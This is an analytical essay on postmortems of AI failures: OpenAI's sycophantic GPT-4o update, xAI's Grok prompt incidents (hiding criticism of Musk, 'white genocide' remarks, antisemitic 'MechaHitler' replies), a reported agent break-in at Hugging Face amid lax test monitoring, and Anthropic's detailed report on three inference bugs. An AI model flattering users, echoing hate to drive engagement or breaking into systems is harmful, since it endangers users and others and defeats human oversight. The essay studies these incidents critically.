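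For the later two, the plaintiffs have a possible answer in the Times investigation. If the version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, as employees told the reporters and Altman more or less conceded, then the rollback didn't remove the defect that the company had apologised for. The answer is weaker for Lines, whose conversations had turned to religious delusion by 1 March, weeks before GG came out, and who would need evidence about still earlier versions. (The rules on using such admissions in court come up with the ChatGPT data exposure of 2023.)

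The sentence that appears in all three of Tech Justice Law's complaints comes from OpenAI's shorter and vaguer post. Because OpenAI had said so little there about what went wrong, the lawyers could apply its one general admission to GPT-4o as a whole. The detailed post is harder to use that way because it ties the failure to particular changes in a particular week. So even from a company lawyer's point of view, the complaints don't clearly show that OpenAI should have published less.

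## xAI's explanations of Grok's behaviour and the question of individual blame

In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publicly blamed an employee for a fault in its chatbot Grok, whereas OpenAI never said who had decided to launch its sycophantic update. Grok also replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. It had two worse failures that year, and xAI blamed the one in May on a breach of procedure and the one in July on a piece of code.

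### February: an employee

xAI had released its Grok 3 model the week before. Users who asked it about disinformation on X, with a setting on that displayed its reasoning, found an instruction to "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) records. The line came from Grok's system prompt.

Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI and its head of engineering, answered complaints on X on Sunday 23 February. He wrote that someone had changed the prompt without asking for confirmation, and that the person was "an ex-OpenAI employee that hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) also quotes him as saying that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk "was not involved at any point".

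Babuschkin's scattered replies contain much of the information needed for a blameless analysis. According to eWeek, he said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help, that code reviewers had missed it, and that "people make mistakes". A good postmortem would have explained why an employee thought that hiding criticism of the owner would help, and how the line got past the reviewers. Mentioning the employee's previous job at OpenAI explained neither, but it suited a company whose owner was openly feuding with OpenAI, and it made the person easier for colleagues to identify.

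Code review should have stopped the change, but Babuschkin announced no improvement to the review process. He thought "the system is working as it should", because xAI let users see its prompts and users had caught the problem. This check works only after a faulty instruction is live, and it depends on outsiders to notice it.

### May: a breach of procedure

On 14 May, Grok began answering innocuous questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory. xAI posted its explanation the following night, US time. In the text VentureBeat reproduced, the company wrote that at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May "an unauthorized modification was made" to the prompt of the bot that replies on X. xAI said the change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies and core values.

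xAI did not disclose who had made the change, as Neowin (2025) noted, or quote the instruction, or give a motive. "Unauthorized" could describe an impulsive engineer, a saboteur, or an employee who mistook a senior colleague's wish for permission. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentions a suspicion, almost as old as Grok, that Musk or his lieutenants had meddled with its answers for political reasons. Babuschkin had at least denied Musk's involvement in February. In May xAI gave readers no way to judge.

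The review of prompt changes had failed again. Reviewers had missed the February change, and xAI said someone had circumvented them in May. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists three promises from the company. xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from altering the prompt without review. It would also set up a 24-hour team to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

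Outsiders could verify only the first promise, to publish the prompts, and xAI kept it (The Decoder, 2025). Publishing them was less of a change than it sounded, because Babuschkin had already boasted in February of "keeping the prompts open".

### July: a piece of code

On Tuesday 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A much fuller explanation appeared on the Grok account late on Friday 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

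According to xAI, an update at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July changed "an upstream code path", meaning code that runs before a request reaches the bot. The update brought back instructions that xAI had supposedly retired. Staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July and ran *ablations*, removing parts of the instructions to see what changed. They traced the behaviour to three lines: a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In xAI's view, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

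This is the best of the three explanations. xAI quoted the wording at fault and tested which lines mattered, which is more than OpenAI reported doing about its thumbs-up signal. But xAI didn't publish the test results, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) also quotes the company's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". That claim seems too simple, because none of the three lines mentions Hitler, and how far a model will go to match the tone of a thread depends partly on its training.

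xAI said it had removed the deprecated code, "refactored the entire system" and published the new prompt. It did not explain who had approved the line about political correctness, or why the company had later retired it. If xAI had dropped those instructions because they had caused trouble before, that would be the most useful fact in the story.

### Whether the May remedies could have prevented July

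The extra checks from May applied to employees who edited the prompt. In July, according to xAI, somebody edited code that determined which instructions Grok received, so those checks may not have applied. xAI didn't say whether anyone had reviewed the update. A safer design would check the complete text that reaches the model, whichever file it comes from.

Publishing the prompts had a similar weakness, since a public copy helps only if it matches the one in use. A separate code path could add instructions that weren't in the GitHub file, and xAI didn't say whether the file had included them.

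The monitoring team should have mattered most, because it was meant to catch problems like a sudden run of pro-Nazi replies. The update was live for 16 hours, from 11 PM until about 3 PM the next day. Staff noticed the replies in the morning, so the update stayed live for at least about three hours afterwards. xAI did not mention the team in its July explanation, although an engineer reviewing a third incident in five months would normally begin with the action items from the second. The team may not have existed yet, may have missed the replies overnight, or may have seen them but lacked the authority to switch the bot off, and each possibility calls for a different fix.

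### The objection that blamelessness protects decision-makers

xAI stopped mentioning individuals as its explanations became more technical. Critics of blameless postmortems see this as the danger of the practice. They argue that investigators who assume everyone acted reasonably can't discover that someone didn't, so a choice ends up looking like an accident. In their view, this most benefits senior leaders, who set the deadlines and staffing levels that investigators later describe as "the system".

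The AI newsletter thezvi quotes a post by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who helped to popularise "iterative deployment", the idea that developers should release models step by step and learn from experience. He still thinks companies should use this approach to learn what they can't learn otherwise, but he objects to shipping products with "already-known" flaws, which he thinks speeds up only the shipping. A company can hardly present a flaw as a surprise if it knew about it before launch.

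xAI's February explanation complicates the objection, because there xAI did blame someone, and the blame protected the leadership. With a culprit who had come from a rival, there was less reason to ask why the reviewers had missed the change or what employees thought Musk wanted. Reason had warned that blaming individuals suits managers who would rather keep the institution out of the matter. Dropping blamelessness would therefore not, by itself, make anyone look harder at executives.

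Defenders of the practice can also point to just culture, which excuses honest error but not recklessness or sabotage. In David Marx's version, managers console someone who slips, coach someone who takes a risk without recognising it or believes it is justified, and discipline someone who consciously disregards a serious risk. The February employee, as Babuschkin described the case, meant well and skipped a step. That calls for coaching, not a public remark about a former employer. Whoever changed the prompt in May bypassed a control, perhaps as a shortcut or perhaps as sabotage, and whether any punishment is fair depends on which it was. xAI could have published its conclusion on this without naming anyone. Dekker's question of who decides which conduct is culpable still applies, because xAI made that decision in private.

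J. Paul Reed, a consultant on software operations, doubts that people can avoid blaming others. He argues that blame is a reflex, and that a team that bans it merely stops admitting to it. He recommends being "blame-aware", which means acknowledging the urge to blame and then looking for the biases behind it, such as hindsight. This is sound advice for a meeting, and it could also help readers who felt in February that the words "ex-OpenAI" explained something. It does less to expose executives, because junior staff would have to voice suspicions about people who control their careers.

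The most promising reply treats accountability as a duty to explain. Allspaw's engineers escaped punishment but owed the company a full account, and there is no obvious reason why an executive should owe less. In July, such an account would have covered who approved the three lines, by role if not by name, and what they were meant to achieve. But a company can stop explaining itself to the public whenever it likes. Colleagues at Etsy could ask an engineer further questions, while X users could not make xAI answer theirs. The duty is binding only if someone, such as a board, a regulator or a court, can demand what the company leaves out.

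### An executive's deliberate decision

In October 2026, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about its agents' break-in that July at Hugging Face, another AI company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports their claim that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives allegedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the models' releases on schedule. The lawmakers took these allegations from the New York Times, so this account is third-hand. They also said OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter.

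If the account is accurate, the executives had the relevant information and weighed it against a release date, so the decision wasn't a slip. The main question is whether they acted reasonably on what they knew, and an assessment can't start by assuming that they did. But the decision wasn't necessarily reckless. Every company accepts some risk to meet a deadline, and a fair judgement would depend on how specific the warning was, how bad the possible harm looked at the time, and what the consequences of a delay would have been. OpenAI's decision to launch the GPT-4o update is easier to excuse, because the testers' unease was vague and the test results were good.

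A deliberate decision of this kind belongs in a postmortem as a contributing factor, along with what the executives knew, what alternatives they had, and who could have overruled them. The case for shielding people is also weaker for executives, who often commission the investigation and approve the public version, and so already have plenty of protection. However, they are hard to keep anonymous, because "the chief executive" identifies one person, while "the on-call engineer" could be any of several.

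More safeguards won't solve this problem on their own. David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports on 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned in October 2026, wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that an inevitable human error doesn't lead to disaster. That would help with mistakes, but an executive in a hurry can still decide to skip one of the safeguards.

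### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. All three worked on safety and had publicly criticised the company or the pace of AI development. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of losing control of AI, while it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

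*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, reconstructs what happened. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, and had helped METR with its investigation. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and the researchers deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company.

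OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for breaking "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its research leaders wrote in a note of 9 October that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. The leaders denied firing anyone for raising concerns and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the note in full. OpenAI also told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

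Balesni called the firing "pretextual". He said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He also said that the one proposal he shared with Greenblatt contained no company secrets and that he had permission to share it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post by Korbak, who wrote that talking to METR was his job. He said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

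Wang said OpenAI had fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, that it hadn't done so, and that she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. If that is the whole story, it is a typical just culture case: she made an honest error, a latent condition made it possible, and she reported it promptly, as safety managers urge people to do. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem, but the company has not said publicly what was.

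People outside OpenAI can't settle whether the reasons were pretexts. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish for legal or privacy reasons, and staff who help auditors can also mishandle secrets. The timing and the unwritten reasons make the researchers' suspicion understandable, but they don't prove a motive. Balesni later said that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

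The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were clear. This matters a great deal for just culture, because people can speak freely only if they know in advance what will get them punished. In an open letter quoted by thezvi, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Soon afterwards, Anthropic set such rules in its own agreement with METR, telling employees to share information with the auditors except in listed categories such as model architectures.

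The evidence that the dismissals frightened other staff is thin. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, and the letter includes a similar claim. These reports are plausible but second-hand, and they come from people in a dispute with the company. No named current employee has confirmed them in the coverage, and no survey has measured the effect. A drop in reported concerns would be hard to interpret, as Edmondson's hospital error counts were, because it could reflect either fewer problems or less willingness to report them.

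On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, so the researchers' fear that it would use the firings to break with METR has not come true (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*; thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). But the terms restrict what employees can tell at least one of the assessors, Apollo Research. Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation (Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Unlike a pilot who reports to NASA, an OpenAI employee outside the list can't have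 such a conversation with Apollo without the employer's knowledge, whether or not the October dismissals frightened anyone.

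## Anthropic's report on three infrastructure bugs, 2025

In August 2025 many users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, thought its answers were getting worse, and some accused the company of degrading it on purpose to save money. Anthropic replied in full on 17 September with *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), blaming three bugs in the systems that run its models. Like xAI after Grok's antisemitic replies in July, Anthropic located the fault in the software around the model, but it explained the mechanism in far more detail.

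| | Routing error | Stray characters | Compiler fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Fix or rollback | 4 September, complete by 18 September | 2 September | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |
| Published share of requests | 0.8%, rising to 16% in the worst hour | None | None |

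### The notices before the report

By late August, developers on Reddit, X and YouTube were sharing examples of broken code and contradictory answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Some speculated that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly changed the models. The host of the podcast Develop Yourself was coding almost entirely with Claude around 30 August, then gradually moved everything to Cursor, a rival tool, because Claude "had gotten so bad. I just couldn't freaking prove it."

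Anthropic first admitted a problem on 29 August, in a notice preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025). It wrote that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers to some requests between 25 and 28 August. It attributed this to an update to its "inference stack", the software that runs a trained model, and said it had rolled the update back for Opus 4.1. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison put the duration at 56.5 hours and thought the notice remarkable, because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

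On the evening of 8 September, US time, Anthropic published a second notice, *Model output quality* (2025), which described two more bugs and denied for the first time that the company ever degraded quality intentionally. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blog post by a customer paying $200 a month, complained that communication had "dropped to zero" until Sam Altman drew attention to the complaints on X. That is a little unfair because it overlooks the notice of 29 August, but that notice covered only the Opus models and described a problem that was mostly over. The worst weekend for Sonnet 4 was still to come, and its users got no explanation until September.

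Anthropic had a commercial reason to explain itself. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Model output quality* that the bugs coincided with the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5, which he considered the first truly competitive coding alternative to Claude in more than a year. On 12 September Anthropic promised a technical postmortem for the following week and published it on time.

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

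A model's *context window* is the amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In August Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a context window of a million tokens and had configured separate servers for this. From 5 August its routing system sent some ordinary short requests to those servers, where Sonnet 4 gave worse answers.

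At first the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and accidentally sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests was much smaller on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

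Anthropic didn't explain why servers set up for long texts did worse on short ones. In a thread about the report on the forum Hacker News, also called *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a user named cyanf guessed that the servers compressed or skipped part of the text to save memory. That guess is consistent with the problem, but nobody at Anthropic confirmed it.

Users in the same thread quoted the 30% figure as a share of all "Claude Code users". One of them, flutas, called this "weasel wording", because counting people who never opened the tool in August would make the share look smaller. Anthropic's text now limits the figure to users "who made requests during this period", which answers the objection, but the page has no correction note.

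Anthropic's accounts also differ on when the error ended. On 8 September it described the error as resolved, with a fix rolled out. In the later report it wrote that it had deployed the fix on 4 September, but that the rollout to its own platform took until 16 September. Some customers' requests may therefore have been misrouted for a week after the company told them the problem was over.

### How Claude picks the next token

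Wowfunhappy, another user in the Hacker News thread, was puzzled that an engineer could introduce a bug that made a language model produce Thai in the middle of an English answer, since nobody writes the model by hand. But people do write the software that turns the model's calculations into text, and a mistake there can produce stray characters.

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and separate code draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This random draw is called *sampling*. The model then repeats the calculation with the new token added to the text. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the vocabulary has only five tokens.

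| Token | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| sofa | 0.250 | 0.850 |
| floor | 0.100 | 0.950 |
| roof | 0.045 | 0.995 |
| thesis | 0.005 | 1.000 |

A real vocabulary has a long tail of tokens like "thesis". Each is very unlikely, but a reply involves hundreds of draws. If the tail had a combined probability of 1%, a reply of 500 tokens would contain about five tokens from it, and any one could spoil a line of code. *Top-p sampling* removes most of the tail. The software sorts the tokens from most to least likely, adds up their probabilities, and stops when the total reaches a threshold, which for Claude is typically 0.99 or 0.999. With a threshold of 0.99, it discards "thesis" and draws from the first four tokens.

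*Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely one.

Top-p sampling needs the largest probabilities in order. Finding the *k* largest numbers in a list is called *top-k*. It is awkward on TPUs, Google's AI chips, because they multiply matrices very fast but compare numbers relatively slowly. Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022) concluded in *TPU-KNN* that the chips of the time couldn't do an exact general top-k efficiently, and proposed a shortcut. The software divides the list into bins, keeps only the largest number in each bin, and sorts the numbers it kept. It loses a number only when a larger one is in the same bin, as when "sofa" shares a bin with the more probable "mat".

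More bins mean fewer losses. If you want the *K* largest numbers and use *L* bins, the expected share you recover is ((*L* − 1)/*L*)^(*K* − 1), according to the formula from Chern and colleagues. For the 50 largest numbers and 980 bins, that is (979/980)^49, or about 95%. Anthropic used the version of the function in JAX, Google's library for this kind of computing, and the JAX documentation gives its default target as 95%. The shortcut can still be slow. In an example in *Faster Approximate Top-K* (2025), from a different part of a model, it took nine times as long as the matrix multiplication before it.

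The shortcut should never lose the largest number overall, because that number is also the largest in its bin. Anthropic relied on this. It was willing to lose a few unlikely tokens for speed, since they hardly ever matter.

### Stray characters

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. An optimisation meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have had almost none. In the example above, this would be like "thesis" jumping from 0.005 to 0.5, so that top-p sampling would no longer discard it. A few people who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

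According to the report, the fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers identified the problem and rolled back the change. The Opus models and dates match the 29 August notice, so this was probably the "inference stack" problem Anthropic had already announced. If so, engineers had removed the faulty change from Opus 4.1 by 28 August but left it on Sonnet 4 for another five days. They may have reversed the Opus update before they knew what was wrong with it. A minute-by-minute timeline like the one in Google's sample postmortem would have made this clear, but Anthropic gave only dates.

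### The workaround and what it was hiding

The compiler fault first appeared earlier, in December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software on their TPUs occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, when it should always choose that token. They wrote a workaround that treated the symptom but didn't find the cause until August 2025.

The cause was rounding. Claude computes its probabilities in bf16, a format that uses 16 bits per number. Between 0.25 and 0.5, bf16 has only 128 possible values, spaced 1/512 apart. The values nearest 0.4 are 0.39844, 0.40039 and 0.40234, so if token A has a probability of 0.4008 and token B has 0.4002, both round to 0.40039 and are tied. In a 32-bit format, neighbouring values in this range are about 0.00000003 apart, so A stays ahead of B.

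The *compiler*, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, may convert some operations to 32 bits because the relevant part of a TPU works in 32 bits anyway. Google's compiler, XLA, does this by default. Some operations therefore ran in 16 bits and others in 32, and they could rank different tokens as most likely. Either format would have been fine if the software had used it throughout.

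Anthropic described the mismatch only in general terms, but an invented example shows how it could make a token disappear. Suppose one operation puts the most likely token at the top of a list, and another fills in the rest with every token except the most likely. The first runs in 16 bits, finds a tie between A and B, and happens to put B at the top. The second runs in 32 bits, correctly identifies A as the most likely, and leaves it out. The list now contains B twice and is missing A, the best choice.

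In late August Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the mismatch. Its engineers believed they had fixed the root cause, so they removed the December workaround. This was reasonable, because old patches make code harder to understand. But the workaround had also been hiding an unknown fault in the approximate top-k operation. For certain models and *batch sizes* (the number of requests a chip handles together), the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, and it could drop the token that the design was supposed to protect.

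The damage depends on how much probability the model gave the lost word or symbol. If the software loses "mat", Claude writes that the cat sat on the sofa, which is harmless. If Claude gives a 98% probability to a closing bracket that a line of code needs and the software loses the bracket, Claude has to choose from options with a combined probability of 2%.

James Reason would have called the top-k fault a latent condition. It had been in the system for some time but did no visible harm until engineers removed the layer that had been hiding it. It was also very hard to study because its behaviour changed with the operations that ran before or after it, and even with whether debugging tools were switched on, so a prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually wrote a short program that triggered the fault and sent it to the Google engineers responsible for the top-k operation.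 The same program gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

Anthropic confirmed the fault only for Haiku 3.5, its small model. User complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern, so Anthropic rolled back the change there too. It couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 despite extensive work, but reversed the change as a precaution. The notice of 8 September had listed Sonnet 4 among the models affected, but Anthropic's later account, written after more research, was less certain.

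The report gives two dates for deploying the rewrite: 25 August in the summary of the bug and 26 August in the detailed explanation. The later date is more likely, because the report's timeline lists separate deployments on 25 and 26 August, and the first caused the stray characters. The notice of 8 September also gives 26 August. The one-day difference matters little here, but customers need dates to check the company's account against their own records.

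Anthropic has since switched to an exact top-k, which its engineers found during the investigation no longer had the prohibitive performance penalty it once did. Anthropic didn't say how long this had been true, so it may have kept using a risky shortcut for months after it was no longer needed.

### Why detection was slow

Thirty days passed between the start of the routing error and the first fix, partly because the fault was rare. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and requests are independent of one another, the chance that 100 in a row all go to the right server is 0.992^100, or about 45%. A user who sends 100 requests therefore has about a 55% chance of at least one bad answer, but most affected users would get only one or two, which are easy to put down to bad luck.

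Requests weren't independent, though. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in that conversation were likely to go there too. If 100 users each have five conversations of 20 requests, and every conversation stays on one server, the overall rate is still 0.8%, or 80 bad answers out of 10,000. But a user's chance of being affected is 1 − 0.992^5, or about 4%. Around four users get 20 bad answers in a row, and the other 96 get none. Real routing fell somewhere between this and fully independent routing. Affected and unaffected users would describe Claude very differently, and both would have good evidence.

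The 30% figure for Claude Code suggests that the harm was indeed concentrated. If each request had independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would have had a 30% chance of a bad answer after 45 requests, and Claude Code can send many requests to carry out a single instruction. Over a month, with a much higher rate at the end, far more than 30% of regular users should have been affected. But the figure could also be low because many people barely used the tool. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how many bad answers each user received, which extr, a user in the Hacker News thread who thought the complaints were exaggerated, would have liked to see.

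Anthropic did not catch the problem in its own tests, which it attributed partly to relying too much on "noisy evaluations". On a hypothetical test of 500 programming problems, of which Claude normally solves 80%, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points from one run to the next. If 0.8% of the requests went to the wrong servers and Claude failed every one of them, the score would drop by only 0.64 points. Detecting that drop with reasonable confidence would take about 16,000 problems. The real drop would have been even smaller, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, for instance by correcting its code on the next attempt.

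By 31 August the routing error was large enough for even a modest test to detect, but only if the test requests went through the same routing system as users' requests. Ordinary alarms would not have gone off, because a misrouted request still counted as successful toward an availability target. Anthropic promised to start running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems to catch such errors, which implies that it hadn't been doing so before.

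The remaining evidence was users' complaints, which increased sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change. Engineers didn't immediately connect the two, because the change seemed routine and they had no good way of matching complaints to recent changes. Complaints are also poor evidence when users already expect a model to get worse. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analysed Reddit posts about AI models before and after 35 releases. It found that some users greeted Opus 4.1 by advising others to save evidence for when Anthropic secretly made it worse.

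In the same study, Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic release followed by a statistically significant turn against the company, with the share of negative posts rising by 6.4 percentage points. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute this partly to the bugs and partly to new weekly usage limits introduced at about the same time. Anthropic staff reading these posts in August would have had trouble telling anger about the limits from evidence of a fault. The researchers date the acknowledged Opus 4.1 bug to 28–31 August, but Anthropic said it had ended just before then.

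Anthropic added that its privacy rules had slowed debugging. The rules limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those users haven't sent in as feedback, so engineers often couldn't look at the bad answers people were describing. Most customers would probably accept slower debugging to protect their privacy. But privacy is a weaker excuse for the delay in finding the stray characters, because a program can count Thai letters in answers to English questions without anyone reading them. Anthropic has since added a test of this kind to its deployment process.

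### "We never reduce model quality"

In the report's most prominent sentence, Anthropic wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". It said that users' problems "were due to infrastructure bugs alone". A Hacker News user, levocardia, thought the report had an unusual amount of technical detail because Anthropic knew that nobody would believe a bare denial.

The detail makes the denial more credible. Anthropic had given engineers at Google, a competitor, a program that reproduced the compiler fault, and a company inventing a cover story would be unlikely to choose one that a competitor could check. A company trying to save money would also have little reason to insert Thai characters into a few answers or to send short requests to servers built for long ones.

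But the word "alone" goes further than the evidence. Anthropic had found three bugs that could explain many complaints. It had also admitted that it couldn't read most of the conversations concerned and couldn't reproduce one of the bugs on the model most people were complaining about. So it could reasonably say that it had found no other cause, but not that no other cause existed. For example, the $200 customer had also complained that Opus 4.1 lost track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words, which none of the three bugs obviously explains.

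Saving computing power did contribute to the problems, though not in the way the critics meant. The stray characters came from an optimisation for speed, and the compiler fault was in a shortcut that Anthropic used because it was faster. In its notice of 29 August, the company had said that it often makes changes to improve "efficiency and throughput" while intending to keep quality the same. On this evidence, Anthropic made changes to run Claude more cheaply or quickly without deciding to give people worse answers, but its tests weren't good enough to show when the changes had that effect.

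Outsiders can't fully verify even this. A user called deepdarkforest believed the degradation was unintentional, but worried that AI companies under financial pressure would be tempted to secretly serve cheaper models, and that customers could never prove it.

### Praise, criticism and no refunds

Engineers mostly admired the report. Clive Chan, who worked at OpenAI, congratulated everyone involved in the debugging and the write-up (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*). In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Willison (2025) was "really glad" to see so much detail, though he thought Anthropic's reputation for reliability had taken a notable hit. The report is also blameless in that Anthropic names no one who deployed a faulty change, though it credits the author, Sam McAllister, and six colleagues who helped.

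Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and tries to make the answers equally good on all of them. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind questioned this decision, which contributed to the bugs. He wondered whether the flexibility was worth the harm to customers and the slower development. Anthropic does this because it needs the capacity, which seems a sound reason for a company short of chips. But engineers have to check every change on three kinds of hardware, and two of the three bugs occurred on only one kind.

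The sharpest technical criticism came from Mike Hearn, a programmer, who noticed an apparent lack of *unit tests*, small automatic checks that engineers run whenever they change a piece of code. The program that Anthropic published to demonstrate the compiler fault only printed its results for a person to inspect. A unit test could have checked that the approximate top-k returned the same largest value as an exact one. Such a test might still have missed this fault, which came and went depending on the surrounding code and the batch size. But it would have taken little effort, and running it on TPUs with a range of batch sizes would have given it a reasonable chance of catching the fault.

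Anthropic was more open about impact than OpenAI had been about its sycophantic update, but only for the routing error. It gave no percentage for the stray characters or the compiler fault, an omission deepdarkforest called "sneaky". There may be an innocent explanation, which Anthropic could have given. Counting misrouted requests only takes a log of which server handled each one, but counting answers in which the software lost a token requires detecting each loss.

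A week before the report, the customer who had paid $200 a month published a list of demands, including a real postmortem with exact causes and times, credits or refunds, and a public dashboard of test scores. Anthropic met the first demand almost completely. It did not mention compensation, and flutas complained that there were no credits for people who had paid full price for a degraded product. Cloud companies commonly give credits when they miss an availability target, but Anthropic had no agreed target for quality. The report doesn't contain an explicit apology either, but Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, apologized on LinkedIn, writing that he was "very sorry" and that it had been "a rough summer".

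Anthropic had already completed some of its action items, which makes them worth more than promises. These include the switch to exact top-k, the test for unexpected characters, and new evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. The remaining items are further improvements to those evaluations, continuous evaluations on live systems, and better tools for investigating users' complaints without compromising their privacy. Like OpenAI's promises after its 2024 outage, they have no dates or owners. Hearn objected that Anthropic's remaining items amounted to relying even more on evaluations, the method that had just failed. Anthropic also promised nothing about how it removes old workarounds, although the compiler fault reached users when one was removed. A simple rule would be to deploy the removal of a workaround separately from the fix that replaces it, so that engineers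 can tell which change caused any new problem.

*Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* (qwesr123) describes a dashboard that independent developers set up, citing the September report as their motivation. It runs Claude Code on a set of programming problems every day and looks for statistically significant declines. It can't identify the cause of a decline, but it gives customers a record that doesn't depend on Anthropic's own account. Customers soon had a use for such a record, because in April 2026, after two months of complaints, Anthropic published another postmortem, this time about faults in Claude Code itself, as Willison (2026) describes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

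## Anthropic's report on Claude Code, 2026

Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* on 23 April 2026, seven months after its report on the three infrastructure bugs. The company again traced weeks of complaints to three overlapping causes, this time in the *harness*, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. The model and the servers running it had worked normally. Claude Code is a harness for programming. The faults also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not customers who called Claude through the API with their own software.

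### Three changes in seven weeks

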